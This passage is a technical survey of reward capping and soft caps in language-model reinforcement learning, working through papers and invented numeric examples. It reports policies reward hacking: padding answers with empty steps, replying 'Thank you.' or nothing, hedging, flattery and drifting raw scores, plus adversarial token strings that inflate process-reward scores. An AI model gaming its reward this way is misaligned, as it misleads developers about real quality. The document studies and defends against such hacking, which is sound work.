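They derived it from the goal that the policy should produce each response in proportion to π_ref × P(good)^(1/β), where P(good) is the probability that a rater would prefer the response to the reference response. The KL-penalized objective leads to a policy proportional to π_ref × exp(reward/β), which matches that goal when the reward is log P(good). At a β of 1, the target is the reference model conditioned on winning one comparison with the reference response, and at a β of 0.1 the condition is winning ten independent comparisons in a row. The table compares the slope of each curve with that of a hard cap at a lead of 3.

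| Lead over the reference | Hard cap | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid are almost the same for responses that score far above the reference but very different for bad ones. The sigmoid flattens at both ends, so a response four points behind the reference gains little from a small improvement. The log-sigmoid is nearly straight in that range, so it keeps rewarding the policy for improving its worst responses, which was one of Wang and colleagues' aims. But it has no lower limit, so one very low score can produce a very large negative reward.

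Neither curve becomes completely flat. Wang and colleagues compare two responses that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and a β of 1, training favors the second by a factor of 10. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01, and with a hard cap below both scores, it is exactly 1. A soft cap therefore keeps the ranking of high-scoring responses, including any errors in it, but makes the differences between them small.

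Whether these differences are small enough depends on β. At the β of 0.005 used in most of Fu and colleagues' runs, with the sigmoid, the target policy still raises the probability of a response with a lead of 6 by a factor of about 22 relative to one with a lead of 4. No exploit, however high its score, can gain more than a factor of about 36 over the response with a lead of 4. As β approaches zero, though, the target policy again puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, however small the difference. A hard cap avoids this by giving the same reward to every response that reaches it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences near the top of a soft cap, as it does below a hard one.

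Switching from raw scores to a sigmoid also changes the balance between reward and KL penalty. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so reward differences shrink to a quarter or less. Keeping β the same is therefore like making the KL penalty at least four times as strong, which could explain part of the sigmoid's benefit in comparisons at the same β. Wang and colleagues addressed this by using smaller penalties for the transformed reward and comparing policies at similar KL divergence.

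The height of a soft cap depends on where the curve is centered, and its steepness is a separate choice. Fu and colleagues tried σ(3 × (lead − 3)), which is steeper and centered three points higher. The reward stays below 0.05 until the lead reaches 2 and passes 0.95 at a lead of 4. A policy that starts with a lead near zero gets almost no signal at first, then a strong incentive to raise its lead by three points. In their runs, the policy learned slowly and later hacked the reward, so a smooth curve centered too high gave little protection.

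### What to log

Once most responses reach a cap, the average capped reward hides how far their raw scores exceed it. If every response scores 5.5 early in a run and 12 later, the average under a cap of 5 is 5 both times. Developers therefore need to log the raw scores. Hugging Face's PPO trainer logs the average score that the reward model returns, which won't show the increase if the developer has built the cap into the reward model. In OpenRLHF, a custom reward function can return the capped score for training and the raw score for the log.

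Developers need to measure the share of samples at the cap separately for each prompt, since an overall share can hide prompts where every sample is at the cap. Hugging Face's standard metrics for PPO and GRPO don't include this share, so developers have to add it.

For GRPO, the most direct sign of saturation is the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward. Hugging Face logs this as the fraction of samples whose group has a reward standard deviation of zero. verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026), a guide for training image generators, treats a value that stays above about 0.5 as a sign of saturation or badly chosen task difficulty. It adds that the average standard deviation within groups usually starts falling earlier.

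The standard deviation over a whole batch is a poor substitute for the standard deviation within each group. If every response to one prompt scores 5 and every response to another scores −2, the batch has a large standard deviation even though neither group gives any signal. Hugging Face's overall reward_std is calculated over the whole batch, while verl-omni averages the standard deviations of the separate groups.

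Counting exact ties also misses near-ties, and under a soft cap it may miss saturation altogether. Leads of 6 and 8, for example, give sigmoid rewards of 0.9975 and 0.9997, which are almost equal but don't count as a tie. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, the reward for any lead above about 6.2 rounds to exactly 1, so the soft cap becomes a hard one. For a soft cap, the standard deviation of rewards within each group, measured before any rescaling, is more informative than the number of ties.

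According to Hugging Face's debugging advice, the total reward should keep rising if training works as intended. Under a cap, it has to level off eventually, even in a successful run. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping at this plateau, because in their PAR runs the win rate was still high when the reward began to flatten. The curve would look the same if the policy had reached the ceiling through exploits, so developers should read some of the responses with the highest raw scores before relying on the plateau.

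## Caps on each step's reward when the policy can collect many

In standard RLHF, a response earns one score when it ends. Other kinds of training give many rewards along the way, such as points in a game or a score for each step of a mathematical solution, and the policy learns to maximize their sum. A cap of c on each reward limits the total to n × c, where n is the number of rewards. A policy that can add steps can raise that limit, which is why *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned that a cap may have to apply to the total.

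### Reward clipping in Atari games

Capping rewards became common practice through research on Atari 2600 video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained agents on seven games with the same network and settings, and changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. The deep Q-network (DQN) that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015 clipped each reward to between −1 and 1.

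The cap was meant to make it easier to find one learning rate that suits every game. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Larger rewards cause larger errors in the network's predictions, and therefore larger updates.

But clipping also changes the goal. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent with clipped rewards mostly maximizes how often it scores, not how many points it gets. The paper gives the value of a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man as 25 points, so ten pellets are worth 250, far less than a 1,600-point ghost. After clipping, the ten pellets earn a total reward of 10 and the ghost earns 1.

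They developed Pop-Art to do without the clip. It keeps rescaling the network's prediction targets to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and adjusts the network's last layer so that rescaling doesn't change existing predictions. When they compared typical gradient sizes across 57 games, the sizes for 95% of the games varied by a factor of more than a million with raw rewards, nearly 10,000 with clipped rewards and less than 100 with Pop-Art.

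Without the clip, the Ms. Pac-Man agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. Scores also rose dramatically in Centipede and Gopher but fell substantially in Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Time Pilot, the agent with unclipped rewards learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to both agents considering only the next dozen or so seconds.

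Overall, Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was only 0.4%, although the mean was 34%, so clipping lowered scores little on the typical game. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests this is because counting rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games, which isn't guaranteed to be true elsewhere.

Later Atari agents mostly compressed the estimated total of future rewards instead of clipping each reward. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this became the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards, and Agent57, the leading agent of the time, used it. With this compression, eating a ghost still counts for more than eating a pellet.

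### Paying a language model for every step

The rules of an Atari game determine when the player scores, but a language model writes its own reasoning steps. If each step earns a reward, the model can easily collect more by adding steps.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), a different group from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, studied this problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution between 0 and 1. To train it, they had a language model complete each partial solution eight times, and they labeled the latest step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with PPO. They gave 5 points for a correct final answer and added each step's score to the total.

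The policy learned to write many short steps that did nothing. When asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it began with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. By the end, each step was one word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The step rewards added up to 146.42.

No step could score above 1, so these rewards already had a cap. The process reward model gave the last steps low scores, but even a low positive score adds to the total. The labels probably contributed to the problem, because an empty step doesn't prevent a later attempt from reaching the right answer and so can easily be labeled correct.

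A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent padding either. Suppose a filler step earns r, and the reference model would add one with probability p. By the formula for the target policy, each filler step multiplies the response's weight by

p × exp(r/β)

Let p be the probability that the reference model writes a filler step, and r the step's reward. If p·exp(r/β) is more than 1, the target policy favors more and more filler, up to the maximum length. At the β of 0.1 that Gao and colleagues used, this happens with a reward of 0.9 per filler step if the reference model would write the step more than about once in 8,100 times. A cap of 0.5 raises that threshold to about once in 148, and a cap of 0.1 raises it to about once in three. Only a cap of zero removes the gain from filler for every p.

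### Letting no step add reward

The first remedy that Gao and colleagues tested, which they call Clip, replaces each step's score with

min(r − η, 0)

where η is a chosen threshold. A step that scores at least η earns nothing, and a worse step earns a negative reward. The formula is equivalent to capping the score at η and then subtracting η. With one score per response, the subtraction would make no difference, because a constant cancels out of the gradient. Here it applies once per step, so longer solutions lose more.

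The following invented example uses an η of 0.7. Useful steps score 0.9 and a wrong step scores 0.1.

| Solution | Sum of raw scores | Capped at 0.7 | Capped at 0.7, then 0.7 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four useful steps | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0 |
| The same, plus 20 filler steps that score 0.8 | 19.6 | 16.8 | 0 |
| The same, plus 20 filler steps that score 0.2 | 7.6 | 6.8 | −10 |
| Three useful steps and a wrong one | 2.8 | 2.2 | −0.6 |

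The cap alone barely reduces the reward for padding. With the subtraction, padding gets a reward of zero at most, and the wrong step now gets a lower reward than filler.

Subtracting 0.7 without a cap would not be enough, because each filler step that scores 0.8 would still add 0.1. Gao and colleagues found the same weakness when they artificially padded correct solutions, which could still earn more than the originals despite a fixed penalty per step. Dividing the scores by the number of steps also failed when the padding repeated the last sentence often enough.

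Clip introduces its own bias, toward very short solutions. Every step risks a penalty and none can earn a positive reward, so an empty solution earns the maximum total step reward of zero. Only the reward for a correct final answer gives the policy an incentive to write anything.

### Step rewards that cancel

The second remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score. The last step earns no step reward because the correctness reward already covers it, and the second-to-last step keeps its full score. Here is an example with five steps.

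| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Delta reward | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sum from this step onward | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

The last step's score is not used. Each score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum equals the first step's score. More generally, the sum from any step before the last equals that step's score. The total therefore can't exceed 1, however many steps the policy adds.

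Using differences to prevent looping is an older idea. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a navigation agent that gets a reward at each landmark and circles one landmark forever. In potential-based reward shaping, each position has a value, and the reward for a move is the new position's value minus the old one's (ignoring any discount for later rewards). Leaving the landmark then subtracts the reward that arriving there added. This method provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The guarantee doesn't apply to Delta, which subtracts in the opposite direction and whose total depends on the first step.

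Delta may also leave a smaller incentive to pad. PPO evaluates a step using the sum of rewards from that point onward. If the policy writes a filler step that scores 0.9, that sum is 0.9 plus any correctness reward, compared with the correctness reward alone if it finishes instead. Applying Clip before Delta removes this difference because filler can then score no more than zero. This follows from the formulas, but Gao and colleagues did not test it separately.

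### Accuracy on MATH

Gao and colleagues tested each reward on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, while sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

| Training reward | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correctness alone | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| With raw step scores, after one pass | 11.2% | 14.7% |
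| With standardized step scores, after two passes | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| With standardized step scores, after five passes | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| With Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| With Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Raw step scores more than halved the starting model's greedy accuracy. Clip prevented this collapse. By itself, it did not beat the correctness reward under greedy decoding, but it had the highest accuracy of all under sampling. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding Clip and Delta to the correctness reward changed greedy accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points and raised sampling accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The evidence that these methods prevent a collapse is therefore much stronger than the evidence that step scores are useful once the collapse is prevented.

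The results for standardized scores also suggest that developers who use Clip can bring back the incentive to pad if they standardize its rewards. Subtracting η removes that incentive only if steps with a reward of 0 stay at 0. Suppose nine out of ten steps in a group earn 0 and one earns −0.5. The mean is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so after standardization each harmless step earns +0.33. If the program then adds up these values, 20 harmless filler steps gain nearly 7 points.

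### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) went further in *Stop Summation* and replaced the sum of step rewards with their minimum. A solution is then worth only as much as its worst step, so adding steps can lower its value but not raise it. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and later steps get zero.

The process reward model learned from human labels for individual steps and could give negative scores. In one training example, the first three steps only planned the solution and scored well, while several later calculations were wrong and scored badly. Summing the rewards made the planning more likely and the wrong calculations less likely, which taught the policy to plan without solving anything. Scoring by the worst step made every step less likely, especially the first wrong one.

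With summed rewards, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. With the minimum in place of the sum and no correctness reward, the average reached 49.3% (the five listed scores average 48.3%). This was about the same as training on correctness alone, and it took only about 30% as many updates to reach a given accuracy on MATH problems.

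These figures come from the best saved version of each model, and the success did not last. By update 270 of the run without a correctness reward, correctness had fallen sharply while the reward was still rising. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for the first sentence cannot depend on whether a solution follows. A harmless opening gets a high score, and if the response ends there, that high score is also the lowest score in the response.

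Adding a correctness reward on a tenth of the problems kept training stable. The combination beat the correctness reward alone on all three starting models, by 2.7 to 5 points on average. The largest gain came almost entirely from AMC23, a benchmark of only 40 problems.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) report an even faster collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on very hard competition problems. The only reward was the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open process reward model. Within 100 updates, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This was a harsh test, because such a small model could rarely have found a correct solution to reinforce.

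Scoring a solution by its worst step did resist another attack. Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. For a smaller process reward model, where they used the last step's score, a string of 100 tokens raised the average from 0.24 to 0.95. They found no such string for the Qwen model, and suggest that raising one step's score lowered others. Worst-step scoring therefore protects against additions to a solution, but a policy can still exploit it by leaving the solution out.

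A better process reward model can delay the problem. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained one without human labels or known answers, and policies exploited it less often and less severely than they did a supervised one. They still say reward hacking is generally considered inevitable when step scores are the only reward.

### When the policy decides what counts as a step

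Even a fixed total can reward extra steps if the policy controls where steps begin and end. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the part of a wrong solution before its first error half the reward of a correct solution. The amount was the same however many steps came before the error, but every token in that part received credit. The policy marked its own steps by writing "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on.

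This led to what they call step inflation: training on this reward greatly increased the number of steps. If a long step goes wrong halfway through, the process reward model marks the whole step as wrong and gives it no credit. If the policy splits the same text into ten short steps, the first five count as correct and earn credit.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues stopped giving credit to the text just before the error, over a span as long as the prompt. This substantially reduced the number of steps, and average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. They concede that the method still depends on the policy's own step markers and that the problem needs a more principled solution. *Break the Block* (2026) reports a similar exploit in a diffusion language model, which generates text in blocks. When nothing limited the number of block markers, the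 model raised its reward by writing more of them.

Agents that use software tools can repeat actions as well as words. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland et al., 2026) describes how an agent could satisfy a judge that looks for repeated repair attempts by running the same test command several times. The paper therefore gives each tool call a reward of 0, or −1 for behavior such as repeated or empty commands. As with Clip, no call can earn a positive reward. Standardizing rewards within each stage of a task can turn a zero into a positive advantage, but the method then averages over the steps in a stage, so extra harmless calls don't add up.

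Another option is to phase out step rewards before the policy learns to exploit them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with extra rewards for inspecting the video, reasoning and reflecting on its work. When the weight on these rewards was fixed, they kept rising after update 30 while the reward for the finished edit fell. The agent probably used so many of its limited interactions on the rewarded habits that it had too few left to complete the edit. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem, and the agent still reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than with a fixed weight.

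## Whether exploitation continues below or at the cap

When a reward model gives one score to a whole response, the policy can't get around a cap by adding steps, as it can when every step earns a reward. But a cap doesn't fix the reward model's flaws. The policy can still increase its reward by exploiting them until its score reaches the cap, where an exploit can earn as much as an honest answer. Raw scores can also keep rising above the cap, although the extra points don't directly increase the reward.

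### Flaws that raise ordinary scores

A preference for long answers is the best-measured flaw in the ordinary range of scores. *ODIN* tested a standard reward model on pairs of responses that people had compared. The model agreed with people 86.8% of the time when they preferred the longer response, but only 39.3% of the time, worse than chance, when they preferred the shorter one. This problem isn't visible in the overall accuracy of about 70%. Always picking the longer response would have been nearly as accurate, since people preferred it in 66% of the pairs.

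None of these mistakes requires an extreme score. Suppose a paragraph of padding adds half a point and the cap is 5. Adding three such paragraphs to a response that scores 3.5 raises its score by 1.5 points, and the cap doesn't reduce that gain. At a β of 0.5, the gain raises the ratio of the padded version's probability to the original's to about 20 times its value under the reference model.

Padding earns no extra reward once a response reaches 5, so the cap removes the incentive to pad answers whose content already scores 5, but not mediocre ones. The policy could earn a mediocre answer's missing 1.5 points either by padding it or by improving its content. The reward is the same either way, so the result depends on which one the reference model already tends to produce and which is easier to learn in training.

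Reward models have other flaws of this kind. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared how often reward models and people preferred the altered version. The mismatch was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, substantial for length and flattery, and about 15% for structured formatting. Fluent, sensible-looking text can have any of these features, so the responses that benefit may never reach the cap.

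The direction of a bias can also differ between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) shortened or lengthened correct answers to mathematics questions while keeping them correct. An older reward model built on DeBERTa favored the verbose answers, but state-of-the-art models can overcorrect and penalize them. A policy trained on a reward model that penalizes verbosity could raise its score by leaving out explanations the user needs.

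### Exploits that tie with honest answers

As β approaches zero, the capped policy becomes the reference model conditioned on reaching the cap. Exploits are then as common in its output as among the reference model's responses that reach the cap. If 80% of those responses are padded, 80% of the policy's responses are too.

Training with a capped reward can still raise the padding rate far above the reference model's, because padding helps responses reach the cap. Suppose the reference model pads 40% of its responses, and 30% of the padded ones reach the cap, compared with 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 responses, 120 padded and 30 unpadded ones reach the cap, so 80% of those at the cap are padded. If the trained model produces only responses that reach the cap, in the same proportions as the reference model, its padding rate doubles from 40% to 80%, even though no response earns more than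 the cap.

Lowering the cap can help, but it has a drawback. In another invented example, 40% of responses are padded, all scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and padding adds half a point.

| Cap, relative to the average unpadded response | Share of responses at the cap that are padded |
|---|---|
| Equal to it | 48% |
| 1 point higher | 56% |
| 2 points higher | 66% |
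| 3 points higher | 75% |

The policy adds the least padding under the lowest cap, but half of all unpadded responses already reach that cap, so it also provides little training signal for improving answers.

Actual training may produce even more padding than these figures indicate, because the gradient favors responses at the cap that are already common, until the KL penalty corrects this.

Before training, a developer can estimate how common exploits will be at the proposed cap by sampling from the reference model, keeping the responses that reach the cap, and counting the exploits among them. The sample will miss very rare exploits, but the 1/p limit keeps those fairly rare in the target policy too.

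A reward with two levels removes some of the incentive to pad below the ceiling but doesn't solve the problem of ties. In their paper on inference-time alignment, Wang and colleagues proved that if training rewards must lie between 0 and some bound B, the best choice for the user gives B to every response scoring above a threshold and 0 to every response scoring below it. With a threshold just under 5, a response that scores 3.5 gains nothing from one paragraph of padding but earns the full reward with three. The proof assumes that the raw score is exactly what the user wants, so an exploit that scores above the threshold counts as a good response.

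A reward between 0 and B provably limits the target policy's KL divergence from the reference model to roughly B/β. With B = 1 and β = 0.005, the limit is 200 nats, which leaves the policy a lot of room to change.

### Why raw scores can drift above the cap

A policy can't control its scores exactly. If its average raw score equals the cap, about half its responses still score below the cap, so raising the average further increases its expected reward. The table assumes a cap of 5 and normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1.

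| Average raw score | Expected reward | Responses below the cap | Groups of eight with at least one below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.60 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 6 | 4.92 | 16% | 75% |
| 7 | 4.99 | 2% | 17% |

The gain shrinks quickly, but a weak KL penalty may not outweigh it. Moving the average of such a distribution by d points requires at least d²/2 nats of KL divergence. If the reference model averages 3 and the spread of scores stays the same, raising the average further adds more penalty than reward beyond about 5.6 when β is 0.1, and beyond about 7 when β is 0.005.

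With perfect optimization, scores would drift much less. For a very small β, the target policy drops responses that score below 5 and keeps the rest in their original proportions, so the average score is about 5.4. A real network can't select responses so precisely, but in practice it can keep unlucky samples above the cap by raising all its scores or making them more consistent. At an average of 6, halving the standard deviation raises the expected reward to 4.996, slightly more than raising the average to 7 would.

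GRPO can strengthen the drift because even a response scoring just below the cap produces a full-size update. At an average score of 7, about one group in six still contains a response below the cap.

The drift is harmless if the policy raises its scores by writing better answers. But padding is well suited to building a safety margin because it slightly raises the score of almost any response. If the policy does this, responses get longer while the average reward barely changes.

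*CoRe* (2026), a paper on video search, describes a similar problem with a cap on length. The developers trained a language model to rewrite search queries, and a relevance model scored only the part of each rewrite that fit within a token limit. Text past the limit didn't affect the reward, so the reward couldn't discourage it. Within the limit, the language model learned to add clauses that mentioned several things the user might want. These clauses raised the relevance scores of results that users had clicked more than those of results they had ignored, which increased the reward. The developers needed two penalties, one for length within the limit and one for exceeding it.

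### Training with bounded rewards

Fu and colleagues found that a bounded reward can reduce exploitation without ending it. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on the raw score, the score kept rising between about steps 1,700 and 4,200 while the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52. With PAR, their sigmoid soft cap, the score and the win rate also diverged, but the win rate ended near 0.62. Direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model, reached about 0.74.

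PAR helped less in the other GRPO runs. Gemma2-9B showed mild reward hacking late in training with or without PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base kept improving in both cases, and its final win rate was about 0.81 with PAR and 0.84 with the raw score.

The difference was much larger with PPO. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate collapsed when PPO used the raw score but stayed above 0.6 with PAR. Fu and colleagues think PAR helps partly by making rewards easier to predict for PPO's critic, which GRPO doesn't have. If they are right, some of the protection in the PPO runs came from steadier training rather than a weaker incentive to exploit the reward model. GRPO's rescaling of small reward differences may also help explain why the difference was smaller there.

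Fu and colleagues also continued PPO training on Gemma2-2B for a second pass through the data. The win rate stayed high with PAR. It declined with min-max scaling, which rescales each score by the lowest and highest seen so far, and with WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. They say that PAR "delays the onset of reward hacking", and two passes are too few to show that PAR prevents it.

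Responses also got longer under bounded rewards. After one pass, their average length on AlpacaEval 2.0 grew from 899 to 1,159 with min-max scaling and 1,207 with PAR, compared with 2,008 with the raw score. Adjusting for length lowered the min-max policy's win rate from 70.9% to 67.0%. Fu and colleagues also trained a policy on the log-sigmoid reward. Its responses averaged 1,556, and the adjustment lowered its win rate from 53.8% to 47.6%, below the 50% that would match the starting model. Length seems to explain part of the apparent improvement, though some of the longer answers may have been more useful.

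### The missing experiment

An overall win rate can't show whether the remaining exploits score below or above the cap. A direct test would be to train the same policy under several caps and count the exploits in each range of raw scores. A literature search found no such experiment.

The hedging experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues comes closest to testing whether exploitation continues below or at the cap. They sorted responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by whether they solved the task and whether they hedged. They then trained the reward model on pairs that differed only in correctness, which was its main goal, and on pairs that differed only in hedging, which gave it a flawed preference for hedging. The number of hedging words in a policy's responses therefore measures how much the policy exploits the flaw.

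Clipping contained the flaw when 10% of the pairs rewarded hedging, but not when 20% did. However, the researchers clipped the most extreme fifth of scores instead of setting a fixed ceiling, and didn't count hedging separately for high-scoring and low-scoring outputs.

The missing test could be run with the same reward models. If the policy mainly hedges to bring weak answers up to the cap, hedging should be most common in responses that would fall short without it. If ties at the cap are the main problem, the policy should hedge about as often as the reference model does in responses that reach the cap. If the policy is building a safety margin, hedging should keep increasing with the raw score after the average reward levels off.

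### Adding a defense against the reward model's errors

A cap doesn't correct the reward model, so developers may want to combine it with a defense that does. For length, the simplest option is to subtract a penalty for every token, which also breaks ties between capped outputs if it is applied after the cap. *ODIN* found that a length penalty helped, but that changing the reward model helped more. Its reward model learns two scores, one that correlates with length and one that does not, and policy training uses only the second.

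This reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on pairs where people preferred the shorter response and fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where they preferred the longer one. According to the paper, the new reward model made clipping unnecessary. But when Fu and colleagues tried the method with PPO and no cap, the policy's responses grew to an average length of 3,672, about four times the starting model's, and won none of the comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0.

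Correcting one bias may also encourage others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers reduce the reward for length, the policy develops related flaws, most likely flattery and a confident tone. It also cites evidence that two-score reward models and length-balanced data more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer response.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a defense that doesn't target a particular bias. They start from the idea that reward hacking often happens when an error gives a bad response a positive advantage, so that training makes the response more likely. Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily each advantage could change sign. For response j, it calculates

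Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

where Aⱼ is the response's score minus the group average, hⱼ is the list of numbers that the reward model's final layer turns into a score, and h̄ is the group's average list. Δⱼ is the smallest change to the final layer's weights that would bring the advantage to zero. The method then multiplies the advantage by

1 − ε/Δⱼ

where ε sets how much error to allow for. In this invented example, ε is 0.15.

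| Response | Advantage | Distance from group average | Δ | Multiplier | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical text, high score | +2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.85 | +1.7 |
| Unusual text, high score | +2 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| Unusual text, fairly high score | +1 | 10 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A cap would treat the first two responses the same because their scores are equal. SignCert-PO gives the unusual one less weight and reverses the update for the last response. In practice, it sets ε separately for each batch so that a fixed fraction of responses get a negative multiplier.

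In tests of the method, a second, stronger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano served as the judge of true quality. The table gives win rates against reference responses on TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and AlpacaFarm (general instructions).

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
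| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training made both policies worse, while SignCert-PO improved them and hardly slowed training. SignCert-PO helped most when the reward model was trained on few comparisons, but one rival defense beat it on TL;DR with Qwen2.5 1.5B. The researchers used the judge's win rates to choose settings for every method, which a developer without such a judge couldn't do.

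With Pythia 1B, the training reward model's accuracy at ranking the policy's own responses fell toward 50% under Dr. GRPO as the policy moved away from the starting model. Under SignCert-PO it stayed around 60%, which suggests that the policy kept to responses the reward model ranked somewhat more accurately. But SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. When the penalty's coefficient β was 0.001, response quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

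SignCert-PO probably handles widespread exploits poorly. If seven of eight responses contain the same padding, they are close to the group average, so the method is unlikely to treat them as unreliable. It also doesn't directly limit very large scores, which Ono and colleagues acknowledge can change the signs of other responses' advantages.

A cap can help when an exploit's score raises the group average above the best legitimate answer's score. Suppose six weak answers score 3, a better one scores 4 and an exploit scores 12. The group average is 4.25, so the better answer gets a negative advantage and training makes it less likely. A cap of 5 lowers the average to 3.375, and the better answer's advantage becomes positive. The exploit still has the highest reward, so a method that weakens its update would be useful alongside the cap.

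Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the scores may be wrong by up to a set total amount. They look for the policy that, under the worst such errors, falls least short of the best policy for the corrected scores. In practice, their method adds a bonus to some sampled responses' scores before GRPO calculates the advantages.

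They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and scored its outputs with a separate reward model. At its peak, their method raised this score by 1.43 points, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more pessimistic version, which guarded against the lowest possible reward instead of the largest loss relative to the best policy, raised it by only 0.79.

All nine methods in their comparison peaked at a KL divergence between 27 and 45 nats and could get worse with further training. At a β of 0.005, a reward bounded between 0 and 1 allows a divergence of up to about 200 nats, so the bound alone would not have kept a policy near those peaks.
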